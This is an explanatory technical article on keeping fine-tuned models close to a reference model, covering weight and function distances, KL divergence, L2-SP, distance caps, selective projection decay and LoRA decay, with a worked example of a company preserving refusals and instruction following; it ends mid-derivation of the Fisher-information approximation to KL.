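# Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained weights, and why small weight changes can still change its behavior

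## What fine-tuning changes and two ways to measure it

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already been trained on other data. Nearly every language model in public use has been fine-tuned, usually several times, and many companies fine-tune a model again for their own work. The extra training can also make the network worse at things it could already do, which researchers call forgetting. To prevent this, developers often keep the new model close to the old one during training. They can measure closeness by comparing the two models' weights, which are the numbers inside the network, or by comparing their answers, and a model can be close to the original by one measure but far from it by the other.

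### From weights to next-token probabilities

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines as a word or part of a word. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model of ordinary size has billions of them, arranged in matrices. The network turns each token of the text into a list of numbers, passes those lists through layers of matrix operations, and ends with a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_i) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

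A model generates all its text, including refusals, from these probabilities. When a user asks for help with a crime, a model that refuses puts most of its probability on tokens that begin a refusal. Training changes this behavior by changing the weights. At each step, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with a target, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly.

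In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of existing text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained in three stages. The first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the second used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a shorter third stage used long documents. Pretraining produces a pretrained model, or base model, which continues text competently but has had little training in how to respond to requests.

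Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, and preference tuning, which uses judgments of which answers are better. In the older form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and, as Türkoğlu explains, limits how far the model moves from a fixed reference model.

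These later stages take much less computation than pretraining, but they produce most of what a user recognizes as the model's way of responding. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Türkoğlu cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3. The share has grown since then. Ettinger and colleagues count about nine days of post-training for their 32-billion-parameter model, including repeated trial runs, after about 47 days of base training.

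Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to run any of these stages with fewer computing resources. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains only an addition to it, BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 W and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under 1 percent as many. LoRA limits the variety of changes that training can make to W but not their size, so it is not itself a distance penalty, although people often use it in the hope of a similar effect.

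### Distance between weights

Let θ denote the list of all a model's weights, and θ0 the same list for the fixed model it is compared with. The weight distance between them is the Euclidean norm ‖θ − θ0‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. *ORBIT* (2026), a method for preserving language skills during fine-tuning, uses this measure. L2-SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) proposed in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, penalizes the square of the model's distance from its starting weights.

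The raw distance between the original and fine-tuned weights grows with the size of the network, so researchers often divide it by the norm of the starting weights. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, did this block by block for eight pairs of open models, each a base model and the instruction-following version built from it. The average relative change ranged from 0.6 percent for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, and was under 5 percent in six of the eight pairs. Yet only two of the 339 weight tensors (matrices and vectors) in Qwen2.5-7B, both small, were identical before and after.

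Reinforcement learning can move weights even less than SFT does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured the change in two Qwen2.5 models with a ratio based on absolute differences, and found about 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and between 0.0035 and 0.0094 after SFT. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of its tensor. No weight moved that far in either a 14-billion-parameter model with full fine-tuning or a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA. The LoRA run also moved the main weight matrices about seven times less, but the two runs differed in model size and length as well, so the difference can't be attributed to LoRA alone.

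A base model and its instruction-tuned version respond very differently to requests, yet by this measure their weights often differ by only a few percent. Since a change that small was enough to produce the behavior a later fine-tuner wants to keep, another change of similar size may be enough to lose it.

### Distance between functions

The alternative is to compare the networks' outputs instead of their weights. In *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) define the squared distance between two networks f and g as the expected value of |f(x) − g(x)|² over inputs x drawn from a data distribution. In practice, one estimates this by averaging over a sample of inputs. For the small image classifiers in their experiments, a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance to within a few percent.

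Their experiments also show how loosely the two distances can be related. They trained three networks from different random starting weights on the same 5,000 images. The networks started far apart in weight space and moved further apart, but in function space they started at nearly the same point and followed nearly the same path early in training. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 50 networks with widely separated weights agreed on 99.2 percent of test predictions. Wang got the effect without any training, by shuffling the internal units of one block of a language model and rewiring their connections to match. The block's outputs stayed the same up to rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruction-following version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

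Unlike weight distance, function distance has to be measured over a stated set of inputs. *LLM DNA* (2025) calls computing it over every possible prompt infeasible and defines it as an expectation over a random sample of prompts. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), which penalizes function distance while fine-tuning image models, likewise averages over an empirical data distribution. A claim that two language models are "functionally close" is therefore incomplete without the prompts used to compare them, since two models can give indistinguishable answers to cooking questions and completely different responses to requests for malware.

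For language models the outputs are probabilities, and the usual way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i)),

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that, for one harmful prompt, the reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning each has probability 0.5. Then

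KL(reference‖fine-tuned) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

With the order reversed,

KL(fine-tuned‖reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The order of the two models matters, so KL is a divergence and not a true distance. Researchers in this field usually call it forward KL when the reference model comes first and reverse KL when the fine-tuned model comes first.

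The average KL also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. If the prompt in the same example is one of 1,000, and the model's answers to the other 999 are unchanged, the average forward KL is only about 0.0004 nats. This is close to zero, even though the model's compliance rate on the prompt that matters has risen from 10% to 50%.

### Which model to stay close to

Both measures compare the fine-tuned model with a reference model, θ0. A chat model typically has several earlier checkpoints that could serve as θ0. For three of the open models studied in *Represented but misread* (2026), *OLMo 2 7B*, *Apertus 1.5 8B* and *OLMo 3 7B*, the developers released checkpoints after each stage of post-training. The choice of checkpoint changes the penalty's effect on safety, even though the formula stays the same.

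Whether a model refuses harmful requests depends largely on post-training, so the raw pretrained model mostly lacks the behavior. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested how much of this behavior can be transferred by copying weights. It used two pairs of models, each with a safety-trained and an unaligned member, and copied parts of the safety-trained weights into the unaligned model. Copying only the feed-forward (MLP) weights, which process each token position separately, restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on three sets of harmful prompts for one pair, and 21, 4 and 17 for the other. These are not general refusal rates, because the test used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the unaligned one answered. Returning fully to the unaligned weights would therefore remove every refusal on these prompts, and a penalty toward such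 weights pulls the model in that direction. It is hard to predict how quickly refusals would fade along the way, because in five of the six searches that added safety-trained blocks one at a time, some additions lowered the number of refusals.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to limit how far RLHF moves a model from its starting checkpoint, in this case a 3-billion-parameter model that had already been instruction-tuned. The methods were penalties on weight distance, a penalty on output change, LoRA, early stopping, and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. They reduced forgetting in reading comprehension, translation and question answering. They also lowered the reward that RLHF was meant to raise, because a pull toward an earlier checkpoint resists what later training adds. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly all comparisons.

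Using the raw pretrained model as the reference may push a model in a direction it already tends to drift. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that post-trained models, when fine-tuned against their post-training, return quickly toward the pretraining distribution. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the proposed explanation that the pretraining corpus influences behavior more than the alignment data because it is vastly larger. That explanation rests on an analogy with data compression and may be incomplete.

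When the reference is an aligned checkpoint, the pull toward it helps preserve the safety training. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) penalizes the forward KL from the frozen aligned model, averaged over a set of alignment prompts, because the model's whole output distribution carries more information than a single refusal phrase. *Two to Tango* (2026) offers a variant for people who have safety-related prompts but no model answers. It also notes that the KL and its gradient are both zero at the first step, when the fine-tuned model and the reference are identical, so the term gives no guidance until training has moved the weights.

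It can be hard to tell which model a paper uses as its reference. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes its reference as, for example, the base or instruction-tuned model "prior to alignment", while *Gradient Surgery* calls its reference "pre-aligned", meaning already aligned. Preference tuning almost always uses the SFT model as the reference, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) points out. This makes sense when the preference-tuned model does not exist yet. For someone who starts from a finished, aligned model, the natural reference is that model itself, but a penalty for moving away from it will preserve its faults as well as its strengths.

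### A company and its documents

Suppose a company wants an assistant that knows its internal documents, so it fine-tunes an aligned open model on them. None of the documents are harmful. The company also wants the assistant to keep refusing dangerous requests, stay honest, and retain its general skill.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes an AI company fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through post-training, on the company's own documents. Training on documents alone raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18 to 43 percent, but lowered its score on IF-eval, a test of instruction following, from 85 to 45 percent. When 30 percent of the training data was general chat data written by the original model, it scored 36 percent on the company questions and 79 percent on IF-eval. No proportion of chat data fully preserved instruction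 following. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

A second phase of training with the original Qwen3-8B as the reference worked best. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to general prompts, and training reduced the reverse KL between its token probabilities and those of the original. Instruction following recovered to 83 percent, and knowledge of the documents was 41 percent. The choice of reference mattered a good deal because the raw base model had not gone through the post-training whose effects the company wanted to restore.

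Thinking Machines measured knowledge and instruction following, but not refusals or honesty. Those need separate tests because even fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety behavior, as *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) notes. A general skill score can't replace these tests. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained versions of Qwen3.6-27B to be wrong about facts the model had already learned. The resulting models became misaligned, but their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within about one point of the original model's. Results on a standard test of compliance with harmful requests were mixed. The version trained to be wrong was the most harmful of the three trained on a fact about Brexit, but the least harmful of the three trained on a fact about Germany's Cannabis Act.

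Suppose the company does write 500 harmful prompts, and its assistant refuses 495 of them. This result measures behavior on tested prompts, but the company mainly cares about requests nobody thought to write down, perhaps in another language or forty messages into a conversation about invoices. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including untested ones. Saying that a model has kept its honesty is a claim about its disposition, just as calling a bookkeeper honest means more than that the audited years were in order. The claim concerns the model's outputs on inputs the test set missed, so it doesn't require a theory of the model's inner life.

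A penalty on outputs acts directly on the behavior the company wants to keep, but only on the prompts it averages over, so keeping that behavior on other prompts depends on generalization. A penalty on weights needs no prompts. If the weights did not move at all, the model would keep every disposition on every input, but it would learn nothing about the documents. Once the weights move, it is unclear how much of that guarantee remains. The company therefore has to find out which kind of closeness, and to which reference, preserves general skill, which preserves refusals, and whether either preserves a disposition such as honesty.

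## Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

The usual way to limit weight distance is to add a penalty for it to the training loss. L2-SP, the version that Li and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, replaces the ordinary fine-tuning loss J(θ) with

J(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ0‖².

SP stands for "starting point", and α sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the added term is α(θ − θ0), so at every step the penalty pulls each weight back toward its starting value in proportion to how far the weight has moved. In the original experiments, θ0 was a raw pretrained network. The company with the internal documents would use its aligned chat model instead.

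Ordinary weight decay uses almost the same formula, (α/2)‖θ‖², but it pulls every weight toward zero. That is reasonable when training starts from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from weights that already hold useful information, and weight decay pulls the network away from them.

An image classifier usually needs a new output layer for its new set of classes, and that layer has no pretrained values to return to. L2-SP therefore applies the penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ0‖² to the layers that both networks share, and ordinary weight decay with its own strength, β, to the new layer. Li and colleagues chose both strengths by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that worked best on held-out data. They chose β = 0.01 every time, while the best α varied from task to task. A language model normally keeps its vocabulary, and therefore its output layer, during fine-tuning, so the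 penalty on distance from the pretrained weights is enough.

The penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. If J is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the training answers, the penalty acts as the negative log of a Gaussian prior over weights, centered on θ0. Minimizing the sum then finds the most probable weights given the prior and the data. Before seeing any new data, the best guess is that each weight keeps its pretrained value, and a larger α means more confidence in that guess. When J is a sum over N training examples, the Gaussian has variance 1/α for every weight. Most software averages the loss instead, so the same α corresponds to a variance of 1/(Nα). An α tuned on 1,000 documents therefore means ten times as much confidence when reused on 10,000.

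This prior assumes that a change of 0.01 is equally unlikely for every weight in the network. Li and colleagues also tested a variant that scales the penalty on each weight by that weight's Fisher information.

### How far the model moves in each direction

L2-SP restrains some changes much more than others. To see which, let θ* be the weights that would minimize J with no penalty, and approximate J near θ* by a quadratic:

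J(θ) ≈ J(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue λ for each direction is the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the weights leave θ* along it. Adding the penalty and setting the gradient to zero gives

H(θ − θ*) + α(θ − θ0) = 0.

Along a single eigenvector this becomes an equation in ordinary numbers, λ(θ − θ*) + α(θ − θ0) = 0, and rearranging it gives

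θ − θ0 = [λ/(λ + α)] · (θ* − θ0).

The model moves a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the way from its starting point to the new optimum. With α = 1, it moves 10/11, or 0.91, of the way in a direction with curvature 10, but only 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, of the way in a direction with curvature 0.1. (The appendix of Li and colleagues writes the penalty without the factor ½, but the result it gives belongs to the form with the ½. Without it, the fraction would be λ/(λ + 2α).)

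The same calculation shows how ordinary weight decay can do harm. Suppose a weight starts at 2, the new task's loss is also lowest at 2, and the curvature is 0.1. L2-SP leaves the weight at 2. Weight decay with α = 1 shrinks it to 0.09 × 2, or about 0.18, because the new task's loss is too flat to offset much of the pull toward zero. If an older skill depended on that weight, the skill gets worse even though the new task didn't require the weight to change.

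L2-SP therefore works well against changes that barely lower the new task's loss, but much less well against changes that lower it a lot, because the curvature in the formula comes entirely from that loss. Suppose the company's documents create a curvature of 10 along a direction that refusals also depend on. With α = 1, the model moves 91 percent of the way, regardless of the effect on refusals. Raising α to 100 cuts this to 9 percent, but it also cuts the move in the direction with curvature 0.1 to 0.1 percent, so the model learns very little.

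This analysis assumes a quadratic loss and training that reaches the minimum. Neither assumption holds for a real network, so the fractions are a guide to which directions move most, but they can't predict how far the weights move.

### Results on image classifiers

Li and colleagues tested the penalty on ResNet-101, a convolutional image classifier, pretrained on either ImageNet (labeled photographs of objects) or Places 365 (scenes). They fine-tuned it on indoor scenes, dog breeds, and general objects, with 30 or 60 training images per class. Each run lasted 9,000 steps, and they repeated each setting five times.

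They measured accuracy on both the new task and the old one. For the old task, they put the original output layer back on the fine-tuned network without retraining. Before fine-tuning, the networks had scored 54.7 percent on Places 365, the source dataset for the indoor scenes, and 76.7 percent on ImageNet, the source dataset for the rest.

| New task | New-task accuracy, weight decay (%) | New-task accuracy, L2-SP (%) | Old-task loss, weight decay (points) | Old-task loss, L2-SP (points) |
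|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP did better than weight decay on both the new task and the original one in all four cases. Fine-tuning on indoor scenes lowered the network's accuracy on Places 365 from 54.7 to 30.6 percent with weight decay, but only to 49.4 percent with L2-SP. L2-SP helped more on the new task when training data were scarce, as the two Caltech rows show.

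L2-SP also changed the network's activations less than weight decay did. For each hidden unit, Li and colleagues calculated how well its original activations predicted its activations after fine-tuning. With L2-SP, the R² was close to 1 in the first layers and around 0.6 in the deepest ones, where it was quite low with weight decay. L2-SP also beat the common alternative of freezing the first few layers, even with the best number of frozen layers. It added less than 1 percent to the computation of a training step.

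These are good results, but the comparison favors L2-SP in two ways. The baseline uses weight decay, which itself pulls the network away from θ0, so some of its forgetting may come from the decay rather than from learning the new task. The new tasks were also close to the old ones. The Stanford Dogs images come from ImageNet, and at least 200 of the 256 Caltech categories also appear there.

### Tasks unlike the pretraining data

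In *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-Tuning*, a different group, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), suspected that L2-SP had benefited from uneven tuning and from tasks similar to ImageNet. They gave weight decay and L2-SP the same hyperparameter search and added four tasks less like ImageNet. L2-SP still had a clear advantage on dog breeds, with an error of 13.86 percent against 16.79 percent for weight decay. On birds, cars and flowers its advantage was between 0.2 and 0.5 points, and on aircraft it was slightly worse, at 13.31 percent against 13.03.

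Similarity to ImageNet can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage was also only 0.5 points on Caltech, one of the most similar tasks. Equal tuning seems to account for part of the change. On dogs, the gap fell from 3.7 points in the original paper to 2.9 here.

Li, Chaudhari and colleagues offer another possible reason for the success of L2-SP. ResNet uses batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant does not change the network's function. Shrinking the weights does change training, because a step of a given size then changes their direction more. The effective learning rate is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the squared norm of the weights. Weight decay shrinks the norm and raises the effective rate, while L2-SP keeps the norm steadier. Since tasks close to the pretraining data benefit from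 a low effective rate, L2-SP may help partly by keeping that rate lower than weight decay does. On the dog task, the L2-SP term grew a great deal in the first few iterations before leveling off, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness to θ0 itself produced the gain. Language models generally use other kinds of normalization, so it is unclear how far this explanation applies to them.

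Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, got similarly mixed results with another network, Inception v4. L2-SP raised accuracy on Caltech from 83.69 to 84.52 percent, but lowered it on cars from 94.59 to 94.42 and on aircraft from 93.78 to 93.29. They write that L2-SP also did worse on textures, but their results table shows higher accuracy with L2-SP, at 78.32 percent against 77.30.

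They also tried applying L2-SP to the lower layers and weight decay to the upper ones. This recovered almost exactly the accuracy lost on cars and did slightly better than weight decay on aircraft, with 93.86 percent. To decide in advance whether to use L2-SP, they suggest comparing a classifier trained on the frozen pretrained features with a whole network trained from scratch, though they acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation. On Caltech and textures, the frozen features did better, by 16 and 8 points, and L2-SP helped. On cars and aircraft, training from scratch did better by almost 29 points, and the best settings left L2-SP out. Four datasets are little evidence for a rule, and Plested and colleagues advise caution in using it elsewhere.

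Neither group measured forgetting. They measured how the penalty affects accuracy on the new task, and the largest drop in either comparison was about half a point. Someone who only wants the best aircraft classifier has no reason to accept that drop, but a company that wants to keep its model's older abilities might well accept it, provided that the penalty does preserve them.

### Strength, learning rate and early stopping

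An α copied from an image experiment can have almost no effect on a language model. Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If they add the L2-SP penalty to the loss, Adam rescales the pull along with everything else, and weights with large gradients get a weaker pull. The decoupled version avoids this by taking the ordinary step first and then applying the pull separately:

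θ ← θ + ηα(θ0 − θ),

where η is the learning rate. Many papers and software packages write this α as λ. Each application removes a fraction ηα of the weight's current displacement.

For a language model, η = 0.00001 and α = 0.1 are ordinary values. Their product is one millionth, so the penalty undoes a millionth of the displacement at each step, or about 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps. Undoing half of it in 1,000 steps would require an α of about 70. The penalty had much more effect in the image experiments. With a learning rate of 0.01 and α = 0.1, one of the values Li and colleagues tried, each step undoes a thousandth of the displacement. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and makes the pull about ten times stronger, and they trained for thousands of steps.

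With α = 0.1, the pull also does little to slow a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign during a run of 1,000 steps at η = 0.00001. Adam moves such a weight by roughly η per step, so it can travel only about 0.01 in the whole run. The pull cancels this motion only when the displacement reaches 1/α, which is 10. The setting "weight decay toward θ0: 0.1" in a configuration file may therefore restrain almost nothing. It is more reliable to record ‖θ − θ0‖ during a trial run and raise α until the distance falls.

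In a run this short, the main thing that keeps the weights near θ0 is that training ends. Li and colleagues describe early stopping as an implicit bias toward the initial solution, and the quadratic approximation shows how strong it is. Under plain gradient descent, each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap in a direction with curvature λ. After t steps the model has covered

1 − (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ 1 − exp(−ηλt)

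of the way to the new optimum. For directions of low curvature this is about ηtλ. L2-SP allows about λ/α in the same directions, so stopping after t steps resembles a penalty with α = 1/(ηt). With ηt = 1, for example, the model covers 0.095 of the way in a direction with curvature 0.1, close to the 0.091 that L2-SP allows with α = 1. In a direction with curvature 10 it goes practically all the way, where L2-SP would have stopped it at 0.91.

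For 1,000 steps at η = 0.00001, the equivalent α is 100, a thousand times the explicit setting of 0.1. Adam does not follow this formula exactly, but the comparison suggests why adding a conventional L2-SP penalty to a short run may make no visible difference. It also suggests that a longer run on the same data restrains the weights less, even if α stays the same. In the image experiments, where the explicit penalty was strong enough to have an effect, adding L2-SP to early stopping improved results.

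### Hard limits and selective penalties

A penalty discourages distance but doesn't cap it. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, imposed a cap instead. They chose a maximum distance γ for each layer and checked it after every training step. If a layer's weights W were still within γ of their pretrained values W0, they left them alone. Otherwise they scaled the displacement back to the limit:

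W ← W0 + (W − W0) · γ/‖W − W0‖.

For example, if a layer had moved a distance of 4 from its pretrained weights, a limit of 1 would shorten that displacement to a quarter of its length without changing its direction.

For linear models with convex losses, penalties and caps are interchangeable because every penalty strength α has a matching cap γ that gives the same solution. The proof assumes that training reaches a minimum of the penalized loss, but developers of deep networks usually stop when validation accuracy levels off. Gouk and colleagues showed that the training loss can still be falling at that point, in which case the penalty has not had its full effect. When they fine-tuned on photographs of pets, many layers under the cap ended exactly at their limit, while the penalty did not hold layers to a comparable limit.

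Capping Euclidean distance also gave better accuracy than L2-SP on six of seven image tasks with ResNet-101. The largest gain was on the aircraft task, from 60.2 to 69.6 percent. L2-SP still beat fine-tuning without regularization, which scored 51.8 percent on that task.

Gouk and colleagues also measured distance by the maximum absolute row sum, which is the largest total of absolute changes in any row of the weight matrix. If the changes in two rows are (0.1, −0.2) and (0.4, 0), the totals are 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.4, compared with a Euclidean distance of about 0.46. Capping the maximum row sum gave the best average rank of all the methods on ResNet-101. Penalizing it instead did worse than L2-SP on all seven tasks, which suggests that enforcing the limit mattered more than the choice of measure.

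They arrived at the cap through a generalization bound, a mathematical guarantee about performance on unseen examples. Let D_j be the largest allowed distance for layer j, B_j the largest allowed size of its weights, and n the number of training examples. With high probability, the expected loss on unseen examples is at most the training loss, plus a small term that shrinks as n grows, plus a term proportional to

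(Σ D_j/B_j) · (Π 2B_j) / √n,

where the sum and the product run over all layers. If no layer can move, the sum is zero and the whole term vanishes, since a model that can't move can't overfit. The number of weights does not appear directly, which matters for networks with millions of them.

However, the product contains a factor of 2 for every layer, so 100 layers would contribute a factor of about 10³⁰. Gouk and colleagues found the bounds too loose to guarantee anything about test performance, even on a small digit classifier. The bounds gave them a reason to try the cap, but the evidence that it works comes from their experiments. Even a tight bound would cover only unseen examples of the new task, not photographs from ImageNet or how a chat model handles a harmful request after training on invoices.

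A cap requires choosing γ, a number with no obvious meaning. If γ is too small, the model underfits. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) describes a similar problem in L2-SP, which applies the same strength to every layer at every step. In its experiments, a large strength kept the model from fitting the new data, and a small one restrained the weights too little. The paper's alternative, selective projection decay, determines at each step which layers to pull back toward their pretrained weights.

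For each layer, the method compares two directions, the one in which the layer has moved since the start, θ − θ0, and the one that would currently reduce the loss, −g, where g is the gradient. If the two broadly agree, the layer's movement so far is still paying off and the method leaves it alone. If their inner product is negative, further movement in the same direction would raise the loss, although the optimizer's momentum may carry the layer that way regardless. The method then applies

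θ ← θ − s·r·(θ − θ0),

where r is the growth in the layer's distance during the latest step, divided by its new distance, and s is a strength that the developer sets.

Suppose a layer's distance has just grown from 2.0 to 2.1, so that r = 0.1/2.1, or about 0.048. With s = 1 the correction brings the distance back to 2.0, and with s = 2 it brings it down to 1.9. Because the correction does not include the learning rate, s means the same thing at any learning rate, unlike the α of L2-SP. Tian and colleagues recommend starting with s = 1.

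They tested the method on CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, by fine-tuning it on one style of picture, such as photographs or sketches, and testing it on the others. The selective method ended much closer to the starting weights than a standard version of Adam did, and it was much more accurate on the unfamiliar styles. This is evidence that limiting how far the weights move helps a model apply its new skill more widely. The test did not measure whether the model also kept its unrelated older skills.

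### Weight decay on LoRA factors

L2-SP needs a second copy of the weights in memory for the whole run, which takes 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each. LoRA doesn't need this copy, because it keeps the original weights frozen and the displacement from them is the added matrix BA. Tian and colleagues point out that ordinary weight decay on A and B, which pulls both toward zero, pulls the whole model toward its starting weights.

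The weight decay option therefore pulls the model away from θ0 and toward zero in full fine-tuning, but toward θ0 in LoRA. In LoRA, θ0 is whichever checkpoint the developer froze.

Decay on the factors penalizes changes slightly differently from L2-SP. Suppose the change BA has size σ in a single direction, where B has length b, A has length a, and ab = σ. The decay penalty is (α/2)(a² + b²). Many pairs of lengths give the same σ, and the penalty is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals ασ. For a change with several independent directions, the smallest penalty is α times the nuclear norm of BA, which is the sum of its singular values. This penalty grows in proportion to the size of the change in each direction, whereas the L2-SP penalty grows with the square of that size.

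Along a single direction where the new task's loss has curvature λ, L2-SP with strength α multiplies the change that would minimize that loss by λ/(λ + α). LoRA decay, which penalizes the nuclear norm, instead subtracts α/λ from the change, or removes it entirely if it is smaller than α/λ. With λ = 10 and α = 1, a change of 3 becomes 2.73 under L2-SP and 2.9 under LoRA decay, while a change of 0.05 becomes 0.045 under L2-SP and zero under LoRA decay. Because LoRA decay leaves large changes nearly intact, it protects a behavior slightly less than L2-SP of the same strength if fine-tuning damages that behavior through one large change.

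These results again apply to training that reaches a minimum, and both LoRA decay and L2-SP have less effect in short runs. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and α = 0.1, a thousand steps of decay shrink each factor by about 1 percent and their product by about 2 percent.

### Learning a new feature at almost no distance

A small theoretical model shows how much the success of L2-SP can depend on where the new learning takes place. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied networks of the form

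f(x) = Σ a_i · max(0, w_i · x).

Each hidden vector w_i detects one feature of the input, and the output weight a_i determines how much that feature affects the output. The main experiment used a network with 21 hidden vectors. Twenty started at the correct values, as if pretraining had already found them, and the last started with a random direction and a length close to zero. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples had to teach the network the missing feature without spoiling the other 20.

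Full fine-tuning with no penalty reached almost zero training loss but did poorly on new examples, because it had distorted the pretrained features. Boursier and Flammarion report that even a slight distortion, with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 between a hidden vector and its correct value, was enough to hurt predictions. L2-SP learned the new feature and kept the old ones largely intact, as did the paper's main method, which trains the output weights much faster than the hidden ones.

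L2-SP succeeded here when Boursier and Flammarion penalized only the hidden vectors and left the output weights free. With 500 inputs, the pretrained vectors had a length of about 22, while the unused one started at about 0.02. A vector that short can be made to point in any direction by moving it at most 0.045, which adds almost nothing to the penalty. A large output weight can then make up for the vector's small length without adding to the penalty. When they penalized all the parameters, the large output weight added substantially to the penalty, and performance dropped substantially.

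In a more realistic test, they actually pretrained a network of 100 hidden vectors and fine-tuned it on a task that used only some of the old features. L2-SP again learned the new feature with little distortion, although training the layers at different speeds seemed to work better. They warn that L2-SP may hinder fine-tuning when a task requires small changes to the pretrained features themselves, because it has no low-penalty way to make them.

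The small penalty for using an unused vector is also a concern for someone trying to preserve a behavior. The penalty depends only on distance, and in this network, moving the hidden weights by less than 0.05 is enough to add a feature that the pretrained model did not have. The penalty would be just as small for a harmful feature as for a useful one.

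## Why equal distances in weights can mean unequal changes in behavior

How much a model's outputs change depends on both the distance and the direction its weights move. In Boursier and Flammarion's small network, a move of 0.05 could point the unused vector at a new feature, but a move of the same size would have turned one of the pretrained vectors by only about a tenth of a degree. For small moves, a formula that accounts for direction converts any change in weights into a KL divergence. The L2-SP penalty leaves direction out because it measures only distance.

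### From a weight change to a KL divergence

Take a single prompt, and let p(y; θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y. Fine-tuning changes the weights from θ0 to θ0 + Δθ. The forward KL between the two models on this prompt is

KL = E[ln p(y; θ0) − ln p(y; θ0 + Δθ)],

where E is an average over the answers y that the reference model would give. When Δθ is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the second logarithm:

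ln p(y; θ0 + Δθ) ≈ ln p(y; θ0) + gᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀMΔθ.

Here g is the gradient of ln p with respect to the weights, and M is the matrix of its second derivatives, both at θ0. Substituting this into the KL gives

KL ≈ −E[g]ᵀΔθ − ½ ΔθᵀE[M]Δθ.

The first term is zero. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so averaging it over answers, each with weight p, leaves the sum of the gradients of all the probabilities. Probabilities always add up to 1, so that sum can't change and its gradient is zero. The same argument removes part of E[M], and what remains is −E[ggᵀ]. The Fisher information matrix is this average without the minus sign,

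F = E[ggᵀ],

and the result is

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

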